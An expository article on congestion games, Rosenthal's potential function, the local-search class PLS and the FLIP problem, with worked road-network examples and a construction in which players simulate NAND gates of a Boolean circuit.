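# Improvement dynamics in congestion games as a model of computation

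## Congestion games, improvement steps and the potential function

A congestion game models people who compete for shared resources, such as roads, communication links or machines. Each player picks a set of resources, and the delay on a resource depends on how many players picked it. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the model in 1973 and proved that every such game has a stable outcome, one in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. His proof also shows that if players switch one at a time, in any order, to choices that are better for themselves, they must eventually reach a stable outcome and stop.

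Economists and engineers use these games to study traffic, network design and load balancing. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems need, became interested in them because selfish switching, much like a running computer program, follows a simple local rule from a starting point until it halts. By choosing the resources and delays carefully, one can build a game whose players evaluate a logic circuit or count in binary as they switch. Such a game still has a stable outcome, but the players may need longer than the age of the universe to reach it.

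### States and steps

A congestion game has n players and m resources. Each player has her own list of strategies, and a strategy is a set of resources. Each resource r comes with a delay function dᵣ, where dᵣ(k) is the delay on r when exactly k players use it. Once every player has chosen a strategy, the game is in a state s. The load nᵣ(s) is the number of players who use r in that state, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays of the resources she uses:

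costᵢ(s) = Σ dᵣ(nᵣ(s)), with the sum running over the resources r in player i's strategy.

The delay on a resource depends only on how many players use it, not on which ones, and is the same for all of them. Roads are the standard example, but *Games with pure equilibria* (Serna, 2026) uses a factory. Each of three orders must go through a cutting machine and then a packing machine, on one of two production lines. The orders are the players, the four machines are the resources, and each order has two strategies, one per line.

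Definitions differ on whether delays may fall as the number of users grows. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, require delays that never fall, while Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006), in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, allow any whole numbers. Falling delays make sense when users share a cost, as in an example from Ackermann (2009), *Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games*, where players build a network together and split the cost of each edge equally among those who use it.

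An improvement step is a change of strategy by one player that strictly lowers her own cost while the others keep theirs. A best response is a strategy with the lowest cost for her, given the other players' strategies. A player who is not playing a best response therefore has an improvement step, but the step need not lead to a best response. An improvement path is a sequence of states in which each state leads to the next by one improvement step. A state in which no player has an improvement step is a pure Nash equilibrium, where "pure" means that each player plays one definite strategy instead of randomising.

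These definitions assume that players know the whole game and the current choices of the others, as Ackermann spells out, and that they care only about their own present cost, without anticipating what anyone will do next. Players also move one at a time, which matters because two players who leave a crowded road together for the same empty one can both end up worse off.

Skopalik and Vöcking (2007), in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, represent a game as a transition graph. Each node is a state, and each arrow is an improvement step from one state to another. An improvement path is a walk along the arrows, and the equilibria are the sinks, the nodes with no outgoing arrows.

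The size of a game as an input depends on how the game is written down. A full table of costs needs an entry for every state, and fifty players with two strategies each have 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that if the input were such a table, simply searching through it would be enough to find an equilibrium. A congestion game has a much shorter description, consisting of each player's strategies and, for each resource, the n values of its delay function. In a network congestion game, the strategies are the paths from a player's starting point to her destination, so the map of the network determines them and they don't need to be listed.

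The delays in this description are written in binary. A number with b binary digits can be as large as 2ᵇ − 1, so a short description can contain enormous delays. In *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, for instance, Scheder and Tantow (2025) use delays of (1 + α)ʲ, where α is a fixed number and j runs through the resources. With α = 2 and j = 100, the delay is 3¹⁰⁰, which has 48 decimal digits and takes only 159 binary digits to write.

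### A network with three players

Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small road network. Players A, B and C each have to get from S to T, and the five edges have these delays:

| Edge | 1 user | 2 users | 3 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SX | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| XT | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| XY | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| SY | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| YT | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Each of the three players can take SXT, SYT or SXYT, so there are 27 states. Suppose A takes SXYT, B takes SXT and C takes SYT. Edges SX and YT then have two users each. A's cost is 3 + 1 + 5 = 9, B's is 3 + 2 = 5, and C's is 4 + 5 = 9.

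C can lower her cost by moving to SXT. She becomes the third user of SX and the second of XT, so her cost is 5 + 3 = 8. Her move lowers A's cost to 7, because A is now the only user of YT, and raises B's from 5 to 8. A then moves to SYT, where no one else uses any part of the route, and her cost falls to 4 + 1 = 5. B and C now have a cost of 6 each. Play stops because any player who switched routes would increase her own cost.

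If A moves first instead, from the same starting state, switching to SXT takes her from 9 to 6 and ends play after one step, with A and B on SXT and C on SYT. So the order of moves affects both how long play lasts and who gets the better route. Checking all 27 states gives exactly three equilibria, one for each choice of the player who takes SYT alone while the other two take SXT.

Selfish play does not always stop. In matching pennies, which Serna uses as a contrast, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The losing player can always win by turning her coin over, but then the other player wants to turn hers, and so on forever.

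### Rosenthal's potential

Rosenthal ruled out such cycles for congestion games by attaching a single number to each state, the potential. For each resource, add up its delays at loads 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the current load. Then add the results for all the resources:

Φ(s) = Σᵣ [ dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(nᵣ(s)) ]

In the starting state of the network above, SX and YT have two users each and contribute 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6. The edges XT, XY and SY have one user each and contribute 2, 1 and 4, so the potential is 18.

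The theorem relies on the fact that when a single player changes her strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as her cost does. To prove this fact, suppose that player i switches from strategy P to strategy Q, changing the state of the game from s to s′.

- A resource in both P and Q, or in neither, keeps its load. It contributes the same amount to Φ as before, and the same amount to her cost.
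- On a resource in P but not in Q, the load drops by one. Its sum loses the last term, dᵣ(nᵣ(s)), which is the delay she was paying there.
- On a resource in Q but not in P, the load rises by one. Its sum gains the term dᵣ(nᵣ(s) + 1), which is the delay she pays there now.

Adding up over all resources gives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = costᵢ(s′) − costᵢ(s).

Fabrikant and colleagues derive the same equation more intuitively. Suppose the players enter the game one at a time, and each is assigned the total delay of her resources at their loads when she arrives, counting herself. These totals add up to Φ, whatever the order of arrival. Let the player who is about to switch arrive last. Her total is then her true cost, and her switch doesn't change the earlier players' totals, so Φ changes by the same amount as her cost.

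Every improvement step lowers the mover's cost and lowers Φ by the same amount, so an improvement path can never return to an earlier state. Since there are finitely many states, every improvement path must end, and it can only end at a state with no improvement steps, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. Every congestion game therefore has a pure Nash equilibrium.

The proof holds whether delays rise or fall with the load. Players need not choose best responses, and they can take turns in any order. The proof requires only that every user of a resource adds exactly one to its load and experiences the same delay as its other users.

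In the three-player network, the path on which C moves first runs like this:

| State | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 5 | 9 | 23 | 18 |
| After C moves to SXT | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 17 |
| After A moves to SYT | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 15 |

The potential drops by 1 when C moves and then by 2 when A moves, which are the amounts they save by moving. The total cost, however, stays at 23 after C's move, because C saves 1 and A saves 2 but B's cost rises by 3. Fabrikant and colleagues warn against reading the potential as a measure of social welfare, because a change in it reflects only the mover's gain and not the move's effect on the other players.

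### Which games have a potential

An exact potential is a function of the state that, whenever one player moves, changes by the same amount as that player's cost. The proof above shows that every congestion game has one. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the converse in 1996, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game, meaning that some choice of resources and delays reproduces all its costs.

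When player i moves, her cost and Φ change by the same amount, so her cost is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other players' choices. To reproduce Φ, the construction uses one resource for each state t, which a player's strategy includes if she plays that strategy in t. The resource has delay Φ(t) when all n players use it and zero otherwise. In state t, only the resource for t has all n users, so these resources add Φ(t) to every player's cost. To supply the remaining term, the construction adds a resource for each player i and each combination of choices by the others. Player i always uses this resource, and another player uses it exactly when she departs from that combination. Its delay is the value of i's remaining term for that combination when i is the only user, and zero otherwise, so it affects only i's cost.

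However, converting a game into an equivalent congestion game requires at least one resource per state, so a game with a short description can become a congestion game with an exponentially long one.

Proving that play ends also doesn't require an exact potential. Fabrikant and colleagues observe that the two changes need only have the same sign. In their example, the party affiliation game, each player joins one of two parties, and each pair of players has a weight, positive for friends and negative for enemies. A relationship is satisfied if the two players are friends in the same party or enemies in different parties. A player's payoff is 1 if her satisfied relationships outweigh her unsatisfied ones, and −1 if the reverse is true. When an unhappy player switches, her payoff rises by 2 whatever the weights are. The total absolute weight of all satisfied relationships minus that of all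 unsatisfied ones also rises, but by an amount that depends on the weights. The negative of this difference falls at every step, so play must end, even though the game is not a congestion game.

The looser definition covers many more games. Fabrikant and colleagues show that it includes essentially all of PLS (Polynomial Local Search), a large class of problems about finding local optima. If the only requirement is a number that falls with every improvement step, then every finite game in which play always ends meets it, because each state can be labelled with the length of the longest improvement path that starts there.

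### Ending and ending soon

Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that play ends. Whether it ends soon is a separate matter, and to discuss it one needs a standard for "soon".

Computer scientists measure running time against the length N of the input, the number of digits needed to write it down. A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of N, such as N² or N³. It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ᴺ. For N = 100, N³ is a million and 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰. A machine that does a billion steps a second would finish N³ steps in a thousandth of a second but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ᴺ steps. Computer scientists usually count polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. This convention is crude, since a method that takes N⁵⁰ steps is impractical, but it has held up well.

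A single improvement step takes little computation by this standard. If the strategies are listed, a player adds up the delays for each one and compares the totals. Ackermann and colleagues note that finding a best response in a network is a shortest-path problem, which fast algorithms can solve. If play is slow, it must be because it takes many steps.

The potential limits the length of an improvement path. Suppose that all delays are whole numbers between 0 and D. The potential is a sum of at most n·m delays, so it lies between 0 and n·m·D. Each improvement step lowers it by at least 1, so no improvement path has more than n·m·D steps. For the three-player network, this bound is 3 × 5 × 8 = 120. The potential there ranges only from 33 (everybody on SXYT) down to 15, so no path has more than 18 steps.

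If D is at most a fixed power of n and m, this bound is polynomial. But the input stores the delays as binary digits, so adding one digit to every delay lengthens the input by at most n·m digits while roughly doubling both D and the bound. With delays of b digits, the bound is about n·m·2ᵇ, which is exponential in the length of the input. Bounds that are polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in their length are called pseudo-polynomial.

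Scheder and Tantow give an example of the gap from outside game theory. The vertices of a graph are split into two groups, and single vertices are moved across as long as each move increases the number of edges between the groups. This number goes up by at least 1 each time and cannot exceed the total number of edges, so the process ends quickly. If the edges have weights and each move must instead increase the total weight between the groups, the process still has to end, but the weights may have many digits, so the same argument no longer shows that it ends quickly. Finding a split that no single move can improve is then as hard as any problem in PLS.

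A large bound also does not imply that improvement paths are long. Multiplying every delay in the three-player network by a million makes the bound a million times larger, but each player prefers the same moves as before, so the transition graph does not change. Large delays make long paths possible, but a path is long only if the potential falls in many small steps. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that some games have states from which every equilibrium is exponentially many steps away. Even in such games, another method might find an equilibrium quickly without following the improvement steps.

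### Boolean circuits

Researchers build games in which play is slow, or an equilibrium is hard to find, by making the players simulate a Boolean circuit, which is a model of a computer. A circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through gates. Each gate computes one bit from one or two others, which may be input bits or the outputs of earlier gates. Some of the gates supply the circuit's output. A circuit has no loops, so it is a directed acyclic graph, and one can evaluate it in a single pass by computing each gate after the gates that feed it.

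A NAND gate ("not and") outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 in the other three cases. It is the only kind of gate one needs. Feeding the same bit x into both inputs gives NOT x, a second NAND used in this way turns NAND into AND, and NAND applied to NOT x and NOT y gives "x or y". Four NAND gates are enough to test whether two bits differ:

- g₁ = NAND(x, y)
- g₂ = NAND(x, g₁)
- g₃ = NAND(y, g₁)
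- g₄ = NAND(g₂, g₃)

With x = 1 and y = 0, the gates output 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the last 1 means that x and y differ. With x = y = 1, they output 0, 1, 1 and 0.

Skopalik and Vöcking design players for NAND gates alone, and *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) adds only NOT gates. These gates are enough because, for any polynomial-time algorithm and any fixed input length, a circuit of polynomially many NAND gates computes the same answers. A congestion game that can imitate one NAND gate and pass its output to the next therefore has the parts for all such computations.

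## Local search, the class PLS and the FLIP problem

Selfish play in a congestion game lowers the potential one move at a time. Programmers also use this method, called local search, on optimisation problems unrelated to games. To find a short tour through a list of cities, for example, a program can start from any tour, exchange two of its edges for two others whenever that makes the tour shorter, and stop at a local optimum, a tour that no such exchange shortens. A quite different tour may still be shorter.

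In *How Easy Is Local Search?*, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) asked how hard it is to find a local optimum. Programs found local optima in reasonable time in practice, but researchers had constructed inputs on which local search takes exponentially many steps. A different algorithm might still be fast on those inputs, as is the case in linear programming. The simplex algorithm solves linear programs by local search, moving from corner to corner of a polytope, and most versions of it need exponentially many steps on some inputs. The ellipsoid method solves them in polynomial time without visiting the corners in between. Johnson and colleagues defined the class PLS to study whether local search problems in general also have polynomial-time algorithms.

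### The definition

A problem in PLS has four ingredients:

- a set of instances, which are the possible inputs, such as tables of distances between cities
- for each instance, a finite set of solutions, each of them a string whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the instance
- for each solution, a whole number as its value, which is to be either maximised or minimised
- for each solution, a set of other solutions that count as its neighbours

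There must also be three polynomial-time algorithms. Start takes an instance and produces some solution. Evaluate takes an instance and a string, checks whether the string is a solution, and if so computes its value. Improve takes an instance and a solution, and either returns a neighbour with a better value or reports that there is none. (The names are descriptive; Johnson and colleagues use letters.)

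The task is to find any local optimum. Running Start once and then Improve repeatedly always reaches one, for the same reason that improvement paths end. Each run of Improve takes polynomial time, but the number of runs may be exponential.

### Equilibria as local optima

Finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a congestion game fits this definition. The instances are games, the solutions are states, and the objective is to minimise the potential. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy. When a player changes strategy, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's cost, so a move lowers the potential exactly when it lowers the player's cost. The local minima of the potential are therefore the pure Nash equilibria.

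The starting state of the three-player road network has potential 18. It has six neighbours, because each player can switch to two other routes. The neighbours have potentials 15, 17, 20, 21, 24 and 25. Improve can return either the neighbour with potential 15, where A has moved to SXT, or the one with potential 17, where C has moved to SXT.

Of the three algorithms, Start gives each player any one of her strategies. Evaluate counts the users of each resource and adds up the delays. Improve goes through the players, computes a best response for each, and returns the new state as soon as it finds a player who would gain. In a road network, a shortest-path algorithm computes the best responses, even when players have exponentially many routes. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) gives the general conditions, which are that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute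 the delays and determine whether a player can improve.

Membership in PLS only puts an upper bound on how hard it is to find an equilibrium. PLS also contains many easy problems, so to show that equilibria are hard to find, one has to compare this problem with the hardest ones in the class.

### FLIP

FLIP is the standard example of a hardest problem in PLS. An instance is a Boolean circuit, and a solution is any string of input bits. The value of a string is the circuit's output, read as a binary number. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit.

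Take a circuit with two inputs that simply copies them to its two outputs, and suppose that the output is to be maximised:

| Input | Output | Outputs after flipping one bit | Local maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 or 2 | no |
| 01 | 1 | 0 or 3 | no |
| 10 | 2 | 0 or 3 | no |
| 11 | 3 | 1 or 2 | yes |

A search that starts at 00 reaches 11 after two flips, whichever bit it flips first. If the outputs were 2, 1, 0 and 3 instead, 00 would also be a local maximum, because both of its neighbours would have lower outputs. Either 00 or 11 would then be a correct answer, even though 11 would have the higher output.

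One can read the answer off a table when the circuit has two inputs, but with a hundred inputs the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Checking a proposed answer would still take only 101 evaluations of the circuit, one for the string and one for each neighbour.

### Reductions and completeness

A PLS reduction from problem K to problem L consists of two polynomial-time maps. The first turns each instance x of K into an instance of L. The second turns solutions of that instance back into solutions of x, and it must turn every local optimum into a local optimum. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding*, call these maps "push" and "pull". A fast algorithm for L then yields a fast algorithm for K, which pushes the instance to L, solves it there, and pulls the solution back.

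For example, to reduce the maximisation version of FLIP to the minimisation version, push adds a NOT gate to every output and pull leaves the input string unchanged. In the two-bit instance, the outputs become 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 11 is the only local minimum.

A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every problem in PLS reduces to it. Johnson and colleagues proved that FLIP is PLS-complete. The proof relies partly on Evaluate running in polynomial time, which means that a circuit of polynomial size can compute the value of any solution. Moves between neighbours are harder to represent, because a solution u and its better neighbour w may differ in many bits, whereas FLIP allows only one flip at a time, and the strings in between may have bad values or not be solutions at all.

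The proof avoids this problem by storing two copies of the solution, followed by two control bits. The circuit runs Improve on the current solution u to find w. Its output values get better as the search changes the second copy from u to w, sets the control bits to 1, changes the first copy to w, and then sets the control bits back to 0. If solutions have p bits, the circuit multiplies the original values by 2p + 4 to leave room for the values of the steps in between.

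Suppose that p = 3, that the value is to be minimised, and that Improve leads from u = 000, with value 5, to w = 011, with value 4. The multiplier is 10, and the construction gives these outputs:

| First copy | Second copy | Control bits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 00 | 50 |
| 000 | 001 | 00 | 48 |
| 000 | 011 | 00 | 47 |
| 000 | 011 | 10 | 46 |
| 000 | 011 | 11 | 44 |
| 001 | 011 | 11 | 43 |
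| 011 | 011 | 11 | 42 |
| 011 | 011 | 10 | 41 |
| 011 | 011 | 00 | 40 |

Eight flips, each of which lowers the output, simulate one step of the original problem. Strings outside these sequences get very large outputs, which fall as the string gets closer to two copies of the solution from Start, so a search that begins at one of these strings soon reaches one of the sequences. The only local minima are strings that contain two copies of a local optimum of the original problem, followed by 00. The pull map returns the first copy.

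Researchers have proved other problems PLS-complete by reducing FLIP to them, often using Krentel's technique of simulating the circuit on the current input and its neighbours at once. One of these problems is Local Max-Cut, the weighted graph-splitting problem described earlier. Scheder and Tantow prove that FLIP remains PLS-complete even when each output of the circuit is the OR of at most four inputs or negated inputs.

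### What completeness implies

A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of PLS, even if it computed a local optimum without examining neighbours. Completeness therefore concerns every algorithm for finding a local optimum, whereas a proof that improvement paths are long concerns only algorithms that follow those paths.

Long improvement paths alone are weak evidence that a problem is hard. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) gives a problem on which local search, from a certain starting point, needs exponentially many steps no matter which improving flips it chooses. Yet the constraints form separate paths and cycles, so dynamic programming finds even the global optimum in polynomial time. Conversely, an ordinary PLS reduction need not preserve path lengths, and carrying long paths over requires a stricter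 kind, called a tight reduction.

Completeness also concerns the worst case, so a problem can be PLS-complete even if programmers find that their local searches finish quickly, as long as some instances are hard.

PLS-complete problems are probably not NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of NP. One NP-hard problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Such an assignment is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable. Nobody knows how to give short proofs of unsatisfiability for all unsatisfiable formulas. Such proofs always exist if and only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

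Johnson and colleagues show that if any PLS problem were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm could then decide satisfiability if it were given local optima of the PLS problem whenever it needed them. For an unsatisfiable formula, a record of the algorithm's run, including the local optima it received, would be a short proof. Anyone could check it by repeating the ordinary steps and using Improve to confirm that each supposed local optimum is one. The argument works because a local optimum always exists, so the record can always be completed.

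Any local optimum solves a PLS problem, and finding one can be easier than finding the one that a given search reaches. Johnson and colleagues describe a search that counts down from 2ⁿ − 1, treating each number as an assignment to the n variables of a formula. The search minimises a value equal to the number itself, except that a satisfying assignment has value 0. Each number's only neighbour is the next one down. The search stops at the first satisfying assignment it meets, or at 0 if there is none. (One can assume that 0 itself does not satisfy the formula.) Predicting where this search stops is NP-hard, but finding a local optimum is trivial, because 0 is always one.

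### Whether PLS problems are easy

As of December 2026, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PLS-complete problem or proved that none exists. A proof that none exists would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can be solved efficiently, including the problem of finding a local optimum.

That question is still open, even after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October that settled several long-standing problems in theoretical computer science, including the unique games conjecture. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to being settled. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted there on 3 December, he still considered it the biggest open problem in mathematics and did not expect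 to live to see a proof. A fast algorithm for PLS could be found without settling P versus NP, since PLS may be easy even if NP is not.

The usual reason to believe PLS is hard is that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for any of its complete problems. Johnson and colleagues add that a polynomial-time method for all of PLS would have to be at least as sophisticated as the ellipsoid method, because linear programming is in PLS.

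Cryptography gives further evidence that PLS has no polynomial-time algorithm. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on a small subclass of PLS in which the task is to find the end of a single, possibly exponentially long line. Several standard assumptions imply that this subclass is hard on average. One is that solving certain systems of linear equations with small random errors, the "learning with errors" problem, takes close to exponential time. A polynomial-time algorithm for PLS would refute that assumption.

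Bitansky and Gerichter proved in 2020 that PLS is hard on average if all algorithms have access to a shared random function, which they can query but not inspect. Fleming, Göös and colleagues build on this result in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026), but caution that such hardness does not in general carry over to problems whose instances are ordinary circuits, which algorithms can inspect. No one has derived the hardness of PLS from only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The case for hardness is good, but it needs stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

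### From arbitrary potentials to congestion games

Fabrikant and colleagues prove that for every instance of a PLS problem there is a game, with polynomially many players, whose pure Nash equilibria are exactly the instance's local optima. Each player controls one part of the solution. When the local search would switch to a better solution, a lead player moves first and the others follow one at a time. The game has a potential in the same loose sense as the party affiliation game.

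The translation is even simpler for FLIP. Each player chooses one input bit, and every player's payoff is the circuit's output. In the two-bit instance, both players receive 0 at 00 and 3 at 11. The output is an exact potential for this game, so a player gains by switching her bit exactly when the flip raises the output.

Potential games whose payoffs are computed by circuits are hard because their payoff rules can contain any circuit. Ahunbay and colleagues show that in these games, even finding a state in which no player uses her worst strategy is PLS-complete.

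A congestion game allows no such payoff rule, because its delays depend only on how many players use each resource. Monderer and Shapley's construction converts the FLIP game into a congestion game, but for a circuit with a hundred inputs it needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ resources, too many for a reduction to write down in polynomial time. To prove that congestion games are PLS-complete, one has to simulate the circuit using only the loads on polynomially many resources. Fabrikant and colleagues proved in 2004 that this is possible, so finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is as hard as any problem in PLS.

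## How players evaluate a logic gate and a circuit

A congestion game can simulate a circuit through loads alone only if its players respond to one another as gates respond to their inputs. Skopalik and Vöcking built a NAND gate from such players in 2007 and published it in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008), as part of a reduction from FLIP to congestion games. Their construction has one player for each input bit and one for each gate.

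### A gate made of three players

Players A and B stand for the two input bits, and G, the gate player, stands for the output bit. Each of the three has one strategy that means 0 and one that means 1. They meet on three resources:

| Resource | Users | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One | any of A, B and G who play 1 | 0 for one or two users, D for three |
| ZeroA | A and G, if they play 0 | 0 for one user, D for two |
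| ZeroB | B and G, if they play 0 | 0 for one user, D for two |

Here D is any positive number. When G plays 1 she uses only One, and when she plays 0 she uses both ZeroA and ZeroB. Her costs depend on what A and B are doing:

| A | B | G's cost if she plays 1 | G's cost if she plays 0 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | D | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | D | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | D | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2D | 1 |

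In the first row, A and B are both on One, so G would be its third user and incur delay D. The two zero-resources are empty, so G can use them without delay. In the second row, only A is on One, so G can join without delay, whereas on ZeroB she would meet B. The third row is the same with A and B swapped. In the last row, G would meet an input player on each zero-resource. The last column is therefore the NAND of the first two.

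The three resources correspond to three rules that together define a NAND gate: the three bits are not all 1, A and G are not both 0, and B and G are not both 0. The players on a resource incur D exactly when they break its rule. Scheder and Tantow use the same method without gates. They start from a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", and turn each clause into a resource. A player uses the resource if her current value does not satisfy the clause, and there is a delay only if none of the players in the clause satisfies it.

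### Giving the circuit a direction

In a circuit, the output of one gate can be an input of several others. In *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2011), a gate player's strategies contain resources of her own gate. Her strategy for 1 also contains the One resource of every gate she feeds, and her strategy for 0 also contains the matching zero-resource of each.

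All users of a resource experience the same delay, so when G is on the wrong value, an input player also incurs D, and she can sometimes avoid it by changing her own bit. Values in a circuit should travel only from the inputs to the output, but a single gate does not prevent them from travelling backwards.

Take a circuit with three input bits and two gates:

- g₂ = NAND(x₁, x₂)
- g₁ = NAND(g₂, x₃)

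The gate nearest the output has the lowest number. If all inputs are 1, then g₂ should be 0 and g₁ should be 1. Suppose D is 9 at both gates and the gate players start with both values wrong, G₂ on 1 and G₁ on 0. G₂ has a delay of 9 at her own gate, where she is the third user of One. If she moved to 0, she would have no delay at her own gate, but she would meet G₁ on a zero-resource of g₁ and incur a delay of 9, so she gains nothing by moving. G₁ has no delay and therefore no reason to move either, so the players are in equilibrium with both gate values wrong.

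Skopalik and Vöcking avoid such false equilibria by making the delays shrink from each gate to the gates it feeds. They number the gates in reverse topological order, so every gate has a higher number than the gates it feeds, and give gate i the delay D = α²ⁱ, where α is a fixed number greater than 1.

Suppose that gate player i is on the wrong value for her current inputs. She pays at least α²ⁱ at her own gate. If she switches, she pays nothing there, and at most α²ʲ at each gate j that she feeds. All those gates have lower numbers, so her new cost is at most

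α² + α⁴ + … + α²⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ < α²ⁱ / (α² − 1).

When a gate player switches from the wrong value to the correct one, her cost falls by a factor of more than α² − 1, whatever the players later in the circuit are doing. If she already has the correct value, the same calculation shows that switching would raise her cost. Each gate player therefore chooses the value her own gate should output and ignores the smaller delays she incurs as an input to later gates.

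For ordinary improvement steps, delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on would be enough, because each power of 2 exceeds the sum of the smaller ones. Skopalik and Vöcking use a steeper scale so that their result also holds for players who ignore small gains. If α is at least 1.62, α² − 1 is at least α, so every correction is an α-greedy step, which lowers the moving player's total delay by at least a factor α. Scheder and Tantow get this margin by using powers of 1 + α, because the powers below (1 + α)ʲ add up to less than (1 + α)ʲ/α.

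The calculation assumes that a player uses at most one resource of each gate she feeds, so the same player cannot supply both inputs of a gate. A NOT gate therefore cannot be made by feeding x into both inputs of a NAND gate, because the One resource would never have more than two users and the gate player could stay on 1 at zero cost even when x was 1. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* instead uses a static player, who has only one strategy and always plays 1, as the second input, since the NAND of x and 1 is NOT x.

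### The two-gate circuit at work

With α = 3, gate 2 has a delay of 3⁴ = 81 and gate 1 has a delay of 3² = 9. The inputs stay at 1. The table lists the costs and Rosenthal's potential for all four states of the gate players.

| G₂ | G₁ | G₂'s cost | G₁'s cost | Potential | Improvement steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 9 | 90 | G₂ to 0, or G₁ to 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 81 | G₂ to 0 |
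| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | G₁ to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the second row, both values are wrong. G₂ now has a cost of 81 at her own gate. If she moves to 0, she still meets G₁ at the other gate, but her cost is only 9, so she moves. This raises G₁'s cost from 0 to 9. G₁ can avoid that cost by moving to 1, where she shares her One resource with only the player for x₃. Both gate players then have a cost of 0, and the circuit's values are correct.

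In the third row, between the two moves, G₂ has a delay of 9 only because G₁ has not yet corrected her value. G₂ could avoid G₁ by going back to 1, but she would then have a delay of 81 at her own gate, so she stays and G₁ has to make the correction. Signals pass from G₂ to G₁ because 9 is the largest delay that G₁ ever faces on a single resource, but it is small compared with the 81 that G₂ would face at her own gate.

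A resource adds to the potential only if every player who can use it does, and this happens only when those players break the gate's rule. The potential is therefore a weighted count of broken rules, with errors near the inputs weighted more heavily than errors near the output, and it is 0 exactly when every gate is correct.

If both gate players start on 1, as in the first row, the order of moves affects the number of steps but not the final state. If G₂ moves first, play ends after one step. If G₁ moves first, she switches to 0, which is right for the current value of g₂. G₂ then changes that value, so G₁ has to switch back to 1, and play ends after three steps.

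Every circuit built this way also has exactly one equilibrium when its inputs are fixed, with every gate at its correct value, and every order of moves leads to it. Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that play ends, and when it does, each gate player is on the NAND of her two inputs. The highest-numbered gate takes only circuit inputs or the constant 1, so its value is determined. The value of the next gate is then determined too, and so on down to the output.

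The number of moves depends on the order in which the players move. If they move in order of decreasing gate number, no player needs to move more than once. In an arbitrary order, a gate player can move once at the start and once more after each change in her inputs. The first player in the chain moves at most once, the next at most twice, and the next at most four times, so K gate players make at most 2ᴷ − 1 moves in total. The three-step path above reaches this limit for K = 2.

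The input players have to be held fixed because they face the same delays as the gate players. In the second row of the table, the player for x₁ also has a delay of 81. If she were free to move, she could play 0 and reduce her delay to 0. The gate values g₂ = 1 and g₁ = 0 would then be correct for the inputs 0, 1, 1 instead of 1, 1, 1. Once a circuit has been evaluated, the input players have a delay of 0 and no reason to move, so they need restraining only while the gates are settling. Skopalik and Vöcking's full reduction restrains them with additional resources whose delays are far larger than those of the gates.

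### Gates with more ordinary delays

A resource with a delay of 0 for two users and 81 for three is not typical of traffic. The zeros are only a convenience. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that replacing them with 1 and multiplying all the other delays by α times the number of resources doesn't change any player's preferences. The sudden jump at the third user is harder to remove.

In Caragiannis and colleagues' own version of the gate, no resource has more than two possible users. The gate player has two strategies that both represent 1. One has a high delay if input A is 1, and the other has a high delay if input B is 1. If at least one input is 0, she can play 1 with no delay, and if both are 1, she has to play 0. Since each resource has at most two users, only two values of its delay function matter, and a linear function can match any two values. For a delay of 0 with one user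 and D with two, that function is D·x − D, where x is the number of users. These delays are therefore linear but have a negative constant term.

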